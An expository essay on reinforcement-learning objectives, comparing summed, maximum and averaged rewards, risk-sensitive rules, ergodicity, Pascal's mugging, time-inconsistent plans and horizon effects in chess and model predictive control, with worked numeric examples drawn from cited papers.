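The hopper's worst steps are usually the ones on which it spends energy. When it is scored by its minimum reward, it avoids those steps by doing nothing, so it falls and the episode ends. The lander stays in the air because the large gain from landing or the large loss from crashing would increase the variance. Designers built both tasks around a sum of rewards. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a summary rule is itself a design problem, so a designer who changes the rule still has to get the rewards right.

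In their last experiment, Tang and colleagues trained an agent to divide money among 11 sectors of the American stock market. The goal was a high Sharpe ratio, which a sum of rewards does not naturally express. They used data from 2006 to 2021, split into ten overlapping periods, and in each period they trained the agent on five years of prices and tested it on a later year. Their method, which computes the ratio exactly from numbers it updates at each step, reached an average test ratio of 1.12. A method that rewards each step with the change in the ratio reached 0.48, and one that uses an approximation to the ratio reached 0.29.

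The evidence that the exact method is better is fairly weak. The standard deviations across five training runs were 0.92, 0.79 and 1.22, and the gap between the best two methods is smaller than the standard deviation of either. However, the exact method was the best or close to it in eight of the ten test years.

### Swapping the maximum and the average

An agent that scores a path by the sum of its rewards can replace each uncertain reward with its average, because the expected sum equals the sum of the expected rewards. This shortcut gives the wrong answer when the agent scores a path by its maximum reward. *To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) traces the mistake to the first attempt at learning from maximum rewards, by Quah and Quek (2006).

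In the delivery example, the expected rewards are −1 and 5 on the short route, and −2 and 5 on the long route. The maximum of the expected rewards is 5 for both, so the routes appear to tie. But the expected maximum is 7.8 on the short route and 5 on the long route. Taking the expectation first hides this difference because it averages the lost parcel into the second reward, whereas an agent that keeps only its best reward would get −1 if the parcel went missing.

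Tang and colleagues argue that both the maximum of the expected rewards and the expected maximum can be sensible goals. The first suits an agent that must choose in advance the one step whose reward it will keep. The second suits an agent that sees all its rewards and then keeps the best, as a chemist does with molecules.

Gottipati and colleagues corrected the swap with a new Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = E[ max( r, γQ(s′, a′) ) ],

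where Q(s, a) is the score of taking action a in state s, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The maximum now sits inside the average. But Q(s′, a′) is itself an average over everything that happens later, so the same mistake returns one step further on. In the delivery example with γ = 1, the equation gives 7.8 if the agent can already see after the first step whether the parcel will arrive. If the agent finds out only when the second reward comes, it gives 5.

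Veviurko and colleagues show that this can lead to the wrong choice. In their example, the first step always earns 6. The agent then chooses between a gamble that earns 12 or 0 and a safer option that earns 9 or 7, with both outcomes equally likely in each case. The expected maximum is (12 + 6)/2 = 9 with the gamble and (9 + 7)/2 = 8 with the safer option. The equation instead takes the maximum of 6 and the average second reward, which gives max(6, 6) = 6 for the gamble and max(6, 8) = 8 for the safer option, so the agent wrongly picks the safer option. When outcomes are random, the equation can underestimate the expected maximum but never overestimates it.

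To fix this, they add the best reward so far, y, to the state. Without discounting, the gamble's score is then (12 + y)/2 for any y up to 12, and the safer option's score is 8 for any y up to 7. The agent should take the safer option if y is below 4 and the gamble if it is above 4. The right action therefore depends on the best reward so far as well as on where the agent is. With discounting, the agent also divides y by γ at each step, because a later reward must be larger to beat the same earlier one.

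The method requires rewards that are never negative. Veviurko and colleagues note that a designer can always meet this requirement when rewards are bounded, for instance by adding a constant, but the constant may change the choice. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 2 after five steps has a discounted value of 1.18, which is more than an immediate reward of 1. If the designer adds 10 to both rewards, the later one has a discounted value of 7.09, which is less than the immediate reward of 11.

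In a maze where random actions sometimes replaced the agent's own, their corrected method learned to reach the goal, while an agent based on Gottipati and colleagues' equation gave very inconsistent results. On two tasks in which a robot arm moves a puck to a target, the corrected method succeeded, but the same learning algorithm failed to learn when it used summed rewards.

They suggest two reasons for this. The learning target changes less during training, because it equals the immediate reward whenever no higher reward is predicted. The maximum also counts a repeated reward only once, so the agent gains nothing by lingering in a promising state, the way the agent in Montezuma's Revenge lingered at the top of the ladder. Both advantages apply only to tasks with a single goal that carries the highest reward.

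### When is the sum justified?

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that maximising an expected sum of rewards can capture everything people mean by goals and purposes. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) work out exactly what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold, but neither confirm nor refute it. They treat a goal as a ranking of lotteries, where a lottery is a set of possible paths with a probability for each. The ranking has to meet five conditions, or axioms.

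| Axiom | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good | Having no view on how justice compares with mercy |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring the train to the bus, the bus to the car and the car to the train |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better | Maximising profit under a limit on average harm |
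| Continuity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing any risk of death, however tiny, for a small gain |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step in front of A and B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step | Caring only about the best step |

The first four are the standard axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, who proved that a ranking of lotteries over paths meets them exactly when each path can be given a number u so that lotteries with higher expected u rank higher. These axioms justify averaging over possible futures, but they don't by themselves make u a sum of rewards.

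The fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues introduced, supplies the sum. Because a ranking contains no explicit strengths of preference, they state the axiom in terms of lotteries. For any step t and any futures A and B, the agent must be indifferent between

- t followed by A with probability 1/(1+γ), and otherwise B;
- t followed by B with probability 1/(1+γ), and otherwise A.

If γ is 1, this is a coin toss, and the agent does not care which of the two futures the extra step delays.

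The proof is short. Let the empty path have u = 0, and let the reward r(t) be the u of a path consisting only of step t. Now take A to be any path h and B to be the empty path. Since the two lotteries are equally good, their expected u must be equal:

[u(t then h) + γ × 0] / (1+γ) = [r(t) + γu(h)] / (1+γ).

Multiplying by 1+γ gives u(t then h) = r(t) + γu(h), which is the Bellman equation for a path. Applying it again to h, and then to what remains, produces

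u = r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …

If γ is the same for every step, this is the ordinary discounted sum. Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, that every ranking by an expected sum of this form satisfies all five axioms. So if an agent's ranking breaks one of the axioms, no such sum can represent its goal.

The limit on average harm is a realistic example. Suppose a delivery firm wants as much profit as possible while keeping its expected safety score at 0 or above. Plan A has a profit of 5 and a safety score of 0. Plan B has a profit of 10 but a safety score of −1, which is below the limit, so the firm prefers A. Now suppose the firm must choose between a 50% chance each of A and C and a 50% chance each of B and C, where plan C has no profit and a safety score of +1. The mixture with A has an expected profit of 2.5 and an expected safety score of 0.5. The mixture with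 B has an expected profit of 5 and an expected safety score of 0, which meets the limit, so the firm prefers it. Mixing both plans with C has reversed the firm's preference, which independence forbids.

Limits on averages are common. For example, a cap on the average emissions of a manufacturer's cars lets cleaner models make up for dirtier ones. The firm's reasoning is similar, though one could object that it is unreasonable, since a coin toss that might have led to plan C does not make plan B safer.

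The expected maximum satisfies the first four axioms but breaks the fifth. In Veviurko and colleagues' example, the safer option is better by 8 to 6 when the agent has earned nothing, but the gamble is better by 9 to 8 after a step that earns 6. A factor from 0 to 1 can weaken or remove a preference, but cannot reverse it. The mean also breaks the fifth axiom, because an earlier reward of 0 reversed the choice between a single 4 and four 3s. A sum of rewards is therefore justified when what has already happened on a path never changes which continuation is better.

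### Goals that need a richer state

In 2021, Abel and colleagues found similar limits by asking instead which sets of acceptable policies a designer can specify with a reward that depends only on the current state and action. They found two kinds of set that no such reward can express. Bowling and colleagues examine both.

One kind of goal that reward cannot express concerns situations that never arise. Suppose the only acceptable policy keeps the agent in the left-hand state forever and takes a particular action in the right-hand state, which the agent never reaches. A policy that differs only in the right-hand state produces the same path and so earns the same reward. Bowling and colleagues exclude such goals from the outset because they take goals to be about what happens. A designer might still care how a robot would act in an emergency that never occurs, but reward can express that concern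 only if the emergency has some chance of happening.

In some tasks, the right action in one state depends on what the agent does in another. Suppose a guard robot passes two doors on every round and should check exactly one of them, no matter which. Let c₁ and c₂ be the rewards for checking each door, and n₁ and n₂ the rewards for passing it by. Checking one door earns c₁ + n₂ or n₁ + c₂ per round, checking both earns c₁ + c₂, and checking neither earns n₁ + n₂. Both acceptable policies would have to earn more than both unacceptable ones. This is impossible because the two acceptable totals add up to the same number as the two unacceptable totals.

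The usual reply is that the state is missing information. If the state also records whether the robot checked the first door, the designer can give a reward of 1 for doing the opposite at the second door, and a sum works again. A maximum can also be turned into a sum if the state includes the best reward so far and each step's reward is the amount by which it raises that best. In Veviurko and colleagues' example, the first step then earns 6. The gamble adds 6 half the time, for an expected total of 9, and the safer option adds 3 or 1, for an expected total of 8. These totals equal the expected maximums, and the ordinary Bellman equation applies.

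This repair works for any ranking that satisfies the first four axioms if the state contains the whole path so far. The designer can then reward each step with the change it makes in u, and, without discounting, these changes add up to the u of the complete path. The reply is therefore correct in principle, but in this extreme case we learn little about goals from it, because all the difficulty is now in the state.

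Keeping a complete record can also take a lot of memory. The robot needs one extra bit and tracking the maximum takes one extra number, but a complete record grows with every step. Bowling and colleagues note that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute the reward. There are also so many possible records that an agent learning a separate value for each would rarely encounter the same state twice.

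## What does averaging over possible futures hide?

An agent that ranks plans by expected return ignores how widely each plan's returns spread and how bad the worst ones are. In the delivery example, the short route returns either 9 or −16 and averages 4, so the agent would rank it equal to a third route that always returned 4.

### Rules that give bad outcomes more weight

A designer can still add up the rewards along each path but replace the average across paths with a more cautious rule. The simplest is the worst-case rule, which scores a plan by the lowest return of any of its possible paths.

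Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is less extreme than considering only the worst case. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, define it as the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. When α = 1, it equals the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks towards 0, it approaches the worst case.

Exponential utility uses every outcome but gives low returns far more weight. It produces a certainty equivalent, the sure return that the agent would accept in place of the gamble:

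CE = −(1/λ) ln E[ e^(−λG) ],

where G is the return and a larger λ means more caution. For small λ, this is roughly the mean minus λ/2 times the variance. With λ = 0.1, the expectation for the short route is 0.8e^(−0.9) + 0.2e^(1.6) = 1.316, so the certainty equivalent is −10 × ln 1.316, or about −2.7.

| Rule | Short route | Long route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 4 | 3 | Short |
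| Worst case | −16 | 3 | Long |
| Mean of the worst fifth (CVaR, α = 0.2) | −16 | 3 | Long |
| Exponential utility (λ = 0.1) | −2.7 | 3 | Long |

All three cautious rules reverse the choice, and milder versions would too. The agent prefers the long route whenever α is below 0.83 or λ is above about 0.018.

The worst case and the worst fifth have the same score here only because the parcel goes missing exactly a fifth of the time. If the chance of loss fell to one in a thousand, the worst case would still be −16, but an agent using either of the other two cautious rules would score the short route at about 8.9 and choose it. Worst-case planning is therefore hard to justify when the risks are known, though it can still guard against errors in the model.

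### The case for the average

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* divides the arguments for expected utility into representation theorems and long-run statistical arguments. The main representation theorem is von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms ranks lotteries by the expected value of some number u assigned to each outcome. Ranking lotteries by their worst case violates the continuity axiom, because any chance of disaster, however small, determines the score, while ranking them by conditional value at risk (CVaR) violates the independence axiom.

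However, the theorem also allows u to be the square root of the return, or −e^(−λG), so a cautious agent can satisfy all four axioms.

The long-run argument does support the return itself. The short route does worse than the long one on 20% of single deliveries. Over 100 independent deliveries, its total falls below the long route's 300 only about 13% of the time, and over 1,000 deliveries, it falls behind about 0.1% of the time. The argument holds only if returns add together across deliveries, the risks are independent, and the agent can survive its losses.

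Defenders of the average can also reply that the way outcomes are scored should account for caution. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of choosing between a sure $900,000 and a 50% chance of $2 million. The gamble has the higher expected payoff, but most people would take the sure money. A concave utility function, in which each extra dollar adds less than the one before, can reproduce that choice. If utility is the square root of the dollar amount, the sure money scores 949 and the gamble averages 707.

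### Does this work when rewards add up over time?

Applying the square root to each reward is the obvious way to make an agent cautious, but it can make the agent avoid uneven rewards even when there is no risk. Suppose one path earns 16 and then 0, while another earns 5 and then 5, and both are certain. The square roots add up to 4 on the first path and 4.47 on the second, so the agent gives up a sure total of 16 for a sure total of 10.

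The designer needs the square root of the total, and Skalse and Abate prove that ordinary rewards cannot provide it. Their theorem covers reward functions that depend only on the current state and action, with a discount factor of at least 0.5. If two such functions rank all conceivable paths in the same order, their returns can differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant, which do not change the agent's attitude to risk. The theorem also rules out logarithmic, quadratic and exponential utility.

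The reason, as with the expected maximum, is that the best action can depend on what the agent has already earned. Suppose an agent wants the highest expected square root of its total, and can take either a sure 4 or an even chance of 10 or nothing. The sure 4 is better if the agent has earned nothing so far (2 versus 1.58), but the gamble is better if it has already earned 100 (10.24 versus 10.20).

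Skalse and Abate note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where only one path leads to each state, so the state already determines the earnings. But the designer would have to know the environment in detail, and the reward would not work in a different one. The general solution is again to use a richer state, which here includes the running total. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that planning then takes much more computation. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) also adds the running total to the state, but for other goals, such as maximising the chance that the return ends above a threshold.

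An agent that maximises exponential utility doesn't need to track its running total of reward if it does not discount. Past earnings of c multiply every option's E[e^(−λG)] by the same factor, e^(−λc), so they never change the ranking. Marthe and colleagues prove that, with a fixed horizon and no discounting, the mean and exponential utility are the only continuous rules that a planner can optimise exactly by working backwards step by step.

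Discounting removes this advantage. It multiplies the returns from a delivery h steps away by γ^h, which has the same effect as reducing λ to λγ^h. With λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, a delivery 20 steps away has an effective λ of about 0.012, so the agent plans to take the short route. If it keeps λ at 0.1 and replans as the delivery gets closer, it switches to the long route. To avoid switching, its policy would have to depend on the time since the start as well as on the state. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) instead looks for the best policy that depends only on the state, and finds no earlier learning algorithm guaranteed to reach it.

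### A gamble that grows on average and shrinks in practice

The long-run argument for maximizing expected reward fails when returns multiply. *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (Peters, 2019) describes a coin toss that raises a player's wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. Mean wealth grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a player with equal numbers of each loses about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

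After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 2.25, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.36 times the starting wealth. Their mean is 1.10, but only one is a gain. After 100 rounds, players who started with 100 have a mean wealth of about 13,000, nearly all of it from a few enormous fortunes. Their median wealth is about 0.52, and only about 14% of them are ahead.

An agent rewarded with its change in wealth would stake everything each round, because this maximises expected final wealth at any horizon. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a standard model-free algorithm learned the game and could choose what share to stake. It lost less than an agent that always stakes everything, but still ended with less than it started with.

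Peters argues that wealth in this game is not ergodic, meaning that its average over many players differs from its average over time for one player. On this view, expected wealth describes a group of people who play in parallel and pool their winnings, so it doesn't help someone who plays alone. Peters recommends maximising the growth rate over time instead. This means maximising the expected change in the logarithm of wealth when gains multiply, and in wealth itself when gains add.

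Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility theory makes no assumption about averages over time. It ranks probability distributions and applies just as well to one person making one choice. The expected value can be a reasonable guide even if nobody receives it.

They also give a case in which the growth rate is a poor guide. A player with $10,000 faces three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 each round, which leaves the player with less than half a cent. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 each round, except for a one-in-10,000 chance that it multiplies wealth by 10^(−200,000) instead. Process B has a more than 99.9% chance of leaving the player with $10 million, but process A has the higher average growth rate. Peters's argument concerns very long play, where the disaster in B would almost certainly happen, so the example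 mainly shows that a long-run criterion can mislead over a short run.

In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019), Meder and colleagues found that people were more averse to risk when gambles multiplied their wealth than when gambles added to it, as Peters's theory predicts. Doctor and colleagues object that the experimenters paid out on only 10 of the 312 choices in each condition, and that people may have been warier of the multiplying gambles because those are harder to work out.

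For a designer, the two sides disagree less than the argument suggests, since an expected-utility agent with logarithmic utility also refuses to stake everything. The designer can reward the change in log wealth at each step. Heads then earns +0.405 and tails −0.511, an average of −0.053, so the agent declines to bet its whole wealth. If it can choose its stake, it does best with a quarter:

| Share of wealth staked | Growth of the mean per round | Growth for a typical player |
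|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | −5.1% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 0% |
| 25% | 1.25% | 0.6% |

This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem, because wealth is already part of the state here.

An agent that doesn't know how its returns grow can't choose the logarithm in advance. Baumann and colleagues describe a method that estimates a suitable transformation from recorded returns and uses changes in the transformed return as the agent's reward. With this reward, the same algorithm learned to win the coin game. So far, researchers have tried this and similar methods only in fairly simple environments.

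Baumann and colleagues also give an example in which the problem is looking too few steps ahead rather than averaging itself. A robot can take a direct route, which earns about 89 per trip with a 1% risk of destruction, or a safe route, which earns 80. The direct route has the higher expected return for a single trip, but a robot that keeps using it will almost surely be destroyed. If the agent plans for 23 or more trips, the safe route has the higher expected total. In the coin game, by contrast, looking further ahead only makes staking everything look better.

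### Tiny chances of vast rewards

The oldest example of a mean that depends on rare, very large wins is the St. Petersburg game, which Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced in 1713. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, a player flips a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2^n if that takes n flips. The probability of taking n flips is 1/2^n, so each possible n adds $1 to the expected prize, which is therefore infinite. An agent that maximises expected money would pay any price to play, even though half of all games pay only $2.

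If the agent values the logarithm of the prize, the game is worth a sure $4. This solves the original puzzle but not the general problem, because the logarithm still has no upper limit. With prizes of e^(2^n) dollars, the expected logarithm is infinite.

In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks an agent for 5 units of reward and promises an enormous but finite amount in return. If the stranger promises 10^15 units and the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the promise is true, the expected gain is 1,000 units, so the agent accepts. A more sceptical agent would accept a larger promise, unless the probability it assigned fell at least as fast as the promised amount rose. Favouring simple worlds, as AIXI does, does not ensure this, because adding a few bits to a program can increase the reward it describes by a far greater factor than it reduces the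 program's weight.

Bounded reward prevents Pascal's mugging. If each step earns between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no return can exceed 100, so a one-in-a-trillion chance adds at most 10^(−10) to the expected return. The agent may still pursue unlikely outcomes when it has to give up little reward to do so. For example, it would give up 0.001 for any chance above 1 in 100,000 of gaining the full 100.

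A bound on the score also removes distinctions the designer may care about. If the score stops rising at 100, the agent prefers a sure 100 to a 99% chance of a million, because the gamble's expected score is only 99.

Tail-risk rules make an agent harder to sway with promises but easier to sway with threats. If the stranger instead threatens a loss of 10^15, with the same one-in-a-trillion probability, the threat lowers the expected return by 1,000 and the mean of the worst fifth of outcomes by 5,000.

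### Plans that the agent later abandons

Tail-risk rules can also make an agent abandon its own plan when nothing unexpected has happened. In an example from Gagne and Dayan, an agent scores plans by the mean of the worst tenth of outcomes. Its first move earns 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to state B. At B, it can take a certain 0 or a gamble that earns 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 2 with probability 0.1.

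At the start, the worst tenth of outcomes consists of all the cases in which the agent reaches B. Gambling there averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, which is better than the sure 0, so the agent plans to gamble. Once at B, the worst tenth consists only of the cases in which the gamble fails, so the gamble scores −2 and the agent takes the sure 0. By its original standard, it scores 0 when it could have scored 0.7.

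*Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) attributes the inconsistency to the same α covering a different set of outcomes at each stage. Agents that replan after every action are fully exposed to this inconsistency. An agent that maximises expected return avoids it here, because it scores the gamble at 0.7 both before and after it reaches B.

One remedy is to adjust α as the agent acts so that later choices serve the original goal. In the example, α would rise from 0.1 to 1 on reaching B, and the agent would gamble as planned. The agent then has to keep track of α as part of its state, and its caution may seem to an observer to vary for no reason.

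Another remedy is to work backwards from the last stage, applying the rule at each stage to the scores from the next. The agent then plans from the outset to take the sure 0, and does so. But its caution compounds with each stage, so after six stages of scoring only the worst tenth, an outcome with a probability of one in a million can decide the score. In a variant of the example, Gagne and Dayan's agent accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing 5.

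A designer can't choose a policy by consistency alone. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) starts with a policy that no other policy uniformly improves on and constructs step-by-step risk rules that make it consistent.

### Mistakes that look like attitudes to risk

An agent can also seem bold or timid because it has calculated wrongly, for example by averaging the predicted states before scoring them. Kudashkina, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Planning with Expectation Models for Control*, distinguish world models that predict the full distribution of next states, a random sample from it, or only its average. The last kind, an expectation model, is compact and easier to learn, but it may predict a state that never occurs. If wind will push a drone 2 metres to the left or right of a pole, an expectation model predicts that the drone will hit the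 pole.

In the coin game, averaging the outcomes before scoring them removes the caution that the designer built into the log reward. The average next wealth is 1.05 times the present wealth, and the log of 1.05 is +0.049, so the agent stakes everything. If it scores each outcome first and then averages the scores, it gets −0.053 and declines the bet.

Averaging the possible states before valuing them gives the same result as averaging their values if value is a linear function of the features that describe the state. Kudashkina and colleagues prove that planning with an expectation model then loses nothing, provided the planner learns values of states and not of actions. Murphy's two-move example shows why this condition matters. The best action earns 30 in either state, so the average state value is 30. But each action on its own averages 15, which leaves out the planner's later ability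 to pick the right one.

The other error is crediting an action for a lucky outcome. Some agents learn from recorded paths to predict which action went with a given return, then take the action predicted for a high return. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows how this fails when outcomes are random. On the delivery job, every path that returned 9 used the short route, so an agent asked for 9 takes that route even if half the parcels on it go missing and the route's expected return is −3.5.

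One test case offers a sure reward of 1 or a gamble that earns 1 half the time and averages −2.5. The recorded paths include both choices equally often. A third of the paths that earned 1 came from the gamble, so an agent asked for 1 gambles a third of the time and averages (−2.5 + 2 × 1)/3 = −0.17. More data would not help, because the failed gambles never match the request. No attitude to risk could justify gambling here, since the gamble never earns more than the sure reward.

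Paster and colleagues prove that such an agent reliably achieves its goal only if knowing that goal gives no information about how chance events turned out. To fix this, they group recorded paths by the agent's behaviour, keeping information about luck out of the grouping, and label each path with its group's average return. On a scale where 1 is the best possible expected return, this raised performance from −0.02 to 1.0 in a gambling task, from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four against a randomised opponent, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048.

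## How does looking further ahead change the choice when predictions are right?

An agent that predicts every reward correctly can still choose badly, because it has to decide how many of those rewards to count. In the small environment that Kaelbling and colleagues use to compare ways of counting future rewards, the agent makes a single choice among three routes. The near route gives a reward of 2 per step after 2 steps without reward. The middle route gives 10 per step after 5 steps, and the far route gives 11 per step after 6.

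| How the agent counts | Near | Middle | Far | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next 5 steps | 6 | 0 | 0 | Near |
| Next 6 steps | 8 | 10 | 0 | Middle |
| Next 16 steps | 28 | 110 | 110 | Tie |
| Next 17 steps | 30 | 120 | 121 | Far |
| All steps, γ = 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | Near |
| All steps, γ = 0.9 | 16.2 | 59.0 | 58.5 | Middle |
| All steps, γ = 0.95 | 36.1 | 154.8 | 161.7 | Far |
| Long-run average per step | 2 | 10 | 11 | Far |

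Once all three routes are yielding reward, the near route returns 2(h−2) over h steps, the middle route 10(h−5) and the far route 11(h−6). The middle route overtakes the near one at h = 5.75, so a planner switches to it at a horizon of 6. The far route ties with the middle one at 16 and is best from 17 onward. Kaelbling and colleagues write that the middle route is best at a horizon of 1,000, but with their rewards it returns 9,950 and the far route returns 10,934.

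With discounting, the returns are 2γ²/(1−γ), 10γ⁵/(1−γ) and 11γ⁶/(1−γ). The near and middle routes tie when γ³ = 0.2, or γ ≈ 0.585, and the middle and far routes tie when γ = 10/11, or about 0.909. The second value corresponds to an effective horizon of 11 steps, whereas a planner with a hard cut-off must look more than 16 steps ahead to choose the far route. The discounting agent switches at a shorter horizon because it gives some weight to the later steps, where the far route keeps gaining.

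How much an agent loses by looking less far ahead depends on the task. Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, prove limits on the loss for planners with accurate models, based on properties of the rewards and of the transitions between states. (With an inaccurate model, a shorter horizon can even help.)

### Average reward and the Blackwell discount factor

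Looking one step further ahead can make an agent's choice worse, even when its predictions are right. In an example from Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, a safe option earns 1 at once and nothing afterwards, while a tempting option earns 0, then 6, then −8. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the safe option. With two steps it sees the 6 and takes the tempting one, and with three it sees the −8 and goes back to the safe one.

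The same happens with discounting. The tempting option is worth 6γ − 8γ², which is above 1 only when γ is between 0.25 and 0.5. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that the best action can switch back and forth any number of times as γ rises, at any chosen values of γ, even when the agent has only two policies.

In any problem with finitely many states and actions, the set of best policies stops changing once γ passes some value below 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik call the lowest such value the Blackwell discount factor, after David Blackwell, who proved in 1962 that some policy is best for every γ close enough to 1. For the three routes, this factor is 10/11.

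A policy that is best above this threshold also has the highest long-run average reward. But a policy with the highest average may not be best above the threshold, because rewards over any finite period don't affect the average. If the far route took a million steps to start producing reward, its average would still be 11. An agent that cares only about the average loses nothing by waiting until tomorrow to set out, and tomorrow it can reason the same way. A Blackwell-optimal policy sets out today, since waiting reduces the total discounted reward for any γ below 1.

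In principle, a designer who wants the long-run optimum can choose a γ above the threshold and use an ordinary discounted planner, but it is hard to know where the threshold lies. Grand-Clément and Petrik give a formula for a safe γ that works for every finite problem with rational rewards and probabilities, but it is extremely conservative. For a deterministic problem with two states and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, the formula gives a γ within about 4 × 10⁻⁸ of 1, an effective horizon of about 26 million steps.

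### Losses pushed out of sight

Chess programs have a perfect model of the rules, so their blunders show the effect of a limited horizon alone. They assume the opponent will make the best reply, rather than averaging over possible replies, and they score the position where the search stops. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, Berliner (1973) called the errors caused by this cutoff the horizon effect.

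The standard example comes from Berliner's thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974). Black's pawns are about to trap White's bishop, and nothing can save it. The program playing White searches three plies (a ply is one move by one side), then plays out any captures before counting the pieces. The pawn move that traps the bishop isn't a capture, so the program misses it if it comes after the third ply. White can delay it that long by offering a pawn, because the offer and Black's capture use up two plies. The search then ends with White down one pawn and the bishop apparently safe.

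On the next move the threat is back, and the program gives up a rook for a bishop to delay it again. By the usual piece values (pawn 1, bishop 3, rook 5), it has now lost 1 + 2 = 3 points and will still lose the trapped bishop, for a total of 6 instead of the 3 it would have lost by giving up the bishop at once. Berliner had seen programs continue like this for five or six moves, going from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

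The horizon can also make a program take a gain too early. In another of Berliner's positions, White can force a pawn through to become a queen, but this takes more than three plies, which is beyond the program's horizon. The program finds only that pushing the pawn immediately wins material, so it does that, and Black gives up a knight to stop the pawn.

Programmers tried searching the chosen line two plies further, which exposes a threat that takes one move to carry out but not one that takes two. Berliner concluded that just moving the horizon could not solve the problem. In practice, better search has greatly reduced it. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020), first published in 1983, describes a won position in which many early programs gave up four pawns trying to save a rook and ended with a draw. When Friedel republished the article, a modern engine won the position even with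 a thousandth of a second per move.

### Estimating what lies beyond the cut-off

The program judged the bishop safe because its score for the final position left out a loss that was already certain. A planner with exact values for the states where it stops would choose equally well if it stopped early. On the three routes with γ = 0.9, the states reached after five steps are worth 20, 100 and 99. Discounting these values by γ⁵ and adding the rewards from the first five steps gives 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, the same totals as counting rewards forever.

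Exact values are rarely available, so planners use learned ones. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot that follows a learned policy until the policy proposes a move that could make a collision unavoidable. A planner then searches n steps ahead for a safe way round, choosing the actions that maximise

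r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(n−1) r_(n−1) + γ^n Q(s_n, a_n),

where Q is the learned estimate of everything from step n onward. In their illustration, two ways round an obstacle look equally good within the planning horizon, but one leads to a puddle just beyond it. The planner avoids the puddle because Q is lower on that side.

The planner multiplies any error in the estimate by γ^n, so the error matters less the further it searches. With γ = 0.9, the factor is 0.59 after 5 steps, 0.12 after 20 and 0.005 after 50. Similarly, Banerjee and colleagues prove that the reward their planner loses during these detours shrinks exponentially with its search depth. But a small error can still change a close choice. After five steps, the values of the middle and far routes are in a ratio of 100 to 99, so overvaluing the far one by a little more than 1% reverses the ranking.

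### Putting things off for ever

Most planners replan after every action and look the same number of steps ahead each time, so their horizon moves forward as they act. Suppose a machine leaks $1 of oil a day and a repair costs $5. A planner with a four-day horizon compares the $5 repair with $4 of lost oil and doesn't repair the machine. It makes the same choice every day, and after 100 days it has lost $100 of oil that a $5 repair at the start would have saved.

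A horizon of six days would fix this, because the repair then pays for itself within view. Other delays persist however far the planner looks. Schwenkel, Hadorn and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly discounted economic MPC without terminal conditions for periodic optimal operation*, analyse a system that costs 1 per step while it waits. For one further payment of 1, it can enter a cycle whose steps cost 0 and 1.5 in turn, an average of 0.75. With a horizon of three steps, the planner compares

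- entering now: 1 + 0 + 1.5 = 2.5;
- waiting one step, then entering: 1 + 1 + 0 = 2.

Waiting looks better because it pushes the loss of 1.5 past the horizon. The planner therefore waits, replans and waits again, losing 1 per step for ever. Waiting looks better by the same 0.5 at every odd horizon from three steps upward. At 101 steps, the planner predicts a loss of 76 if it enters the cycle now and 75.5 if it waits, so it still never moves. A planner that looked only two steps ahead would enter the cycle at once.

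An agent can also have the right destination in its plan and still not reach it. *Periodic optimal control of nonlinear constrained systems using economic model predictive control* (2020) gives an example in which the controller correctly identifies the lowest-cost cycle as its target but stays where it is, at a cost of 1 per step.

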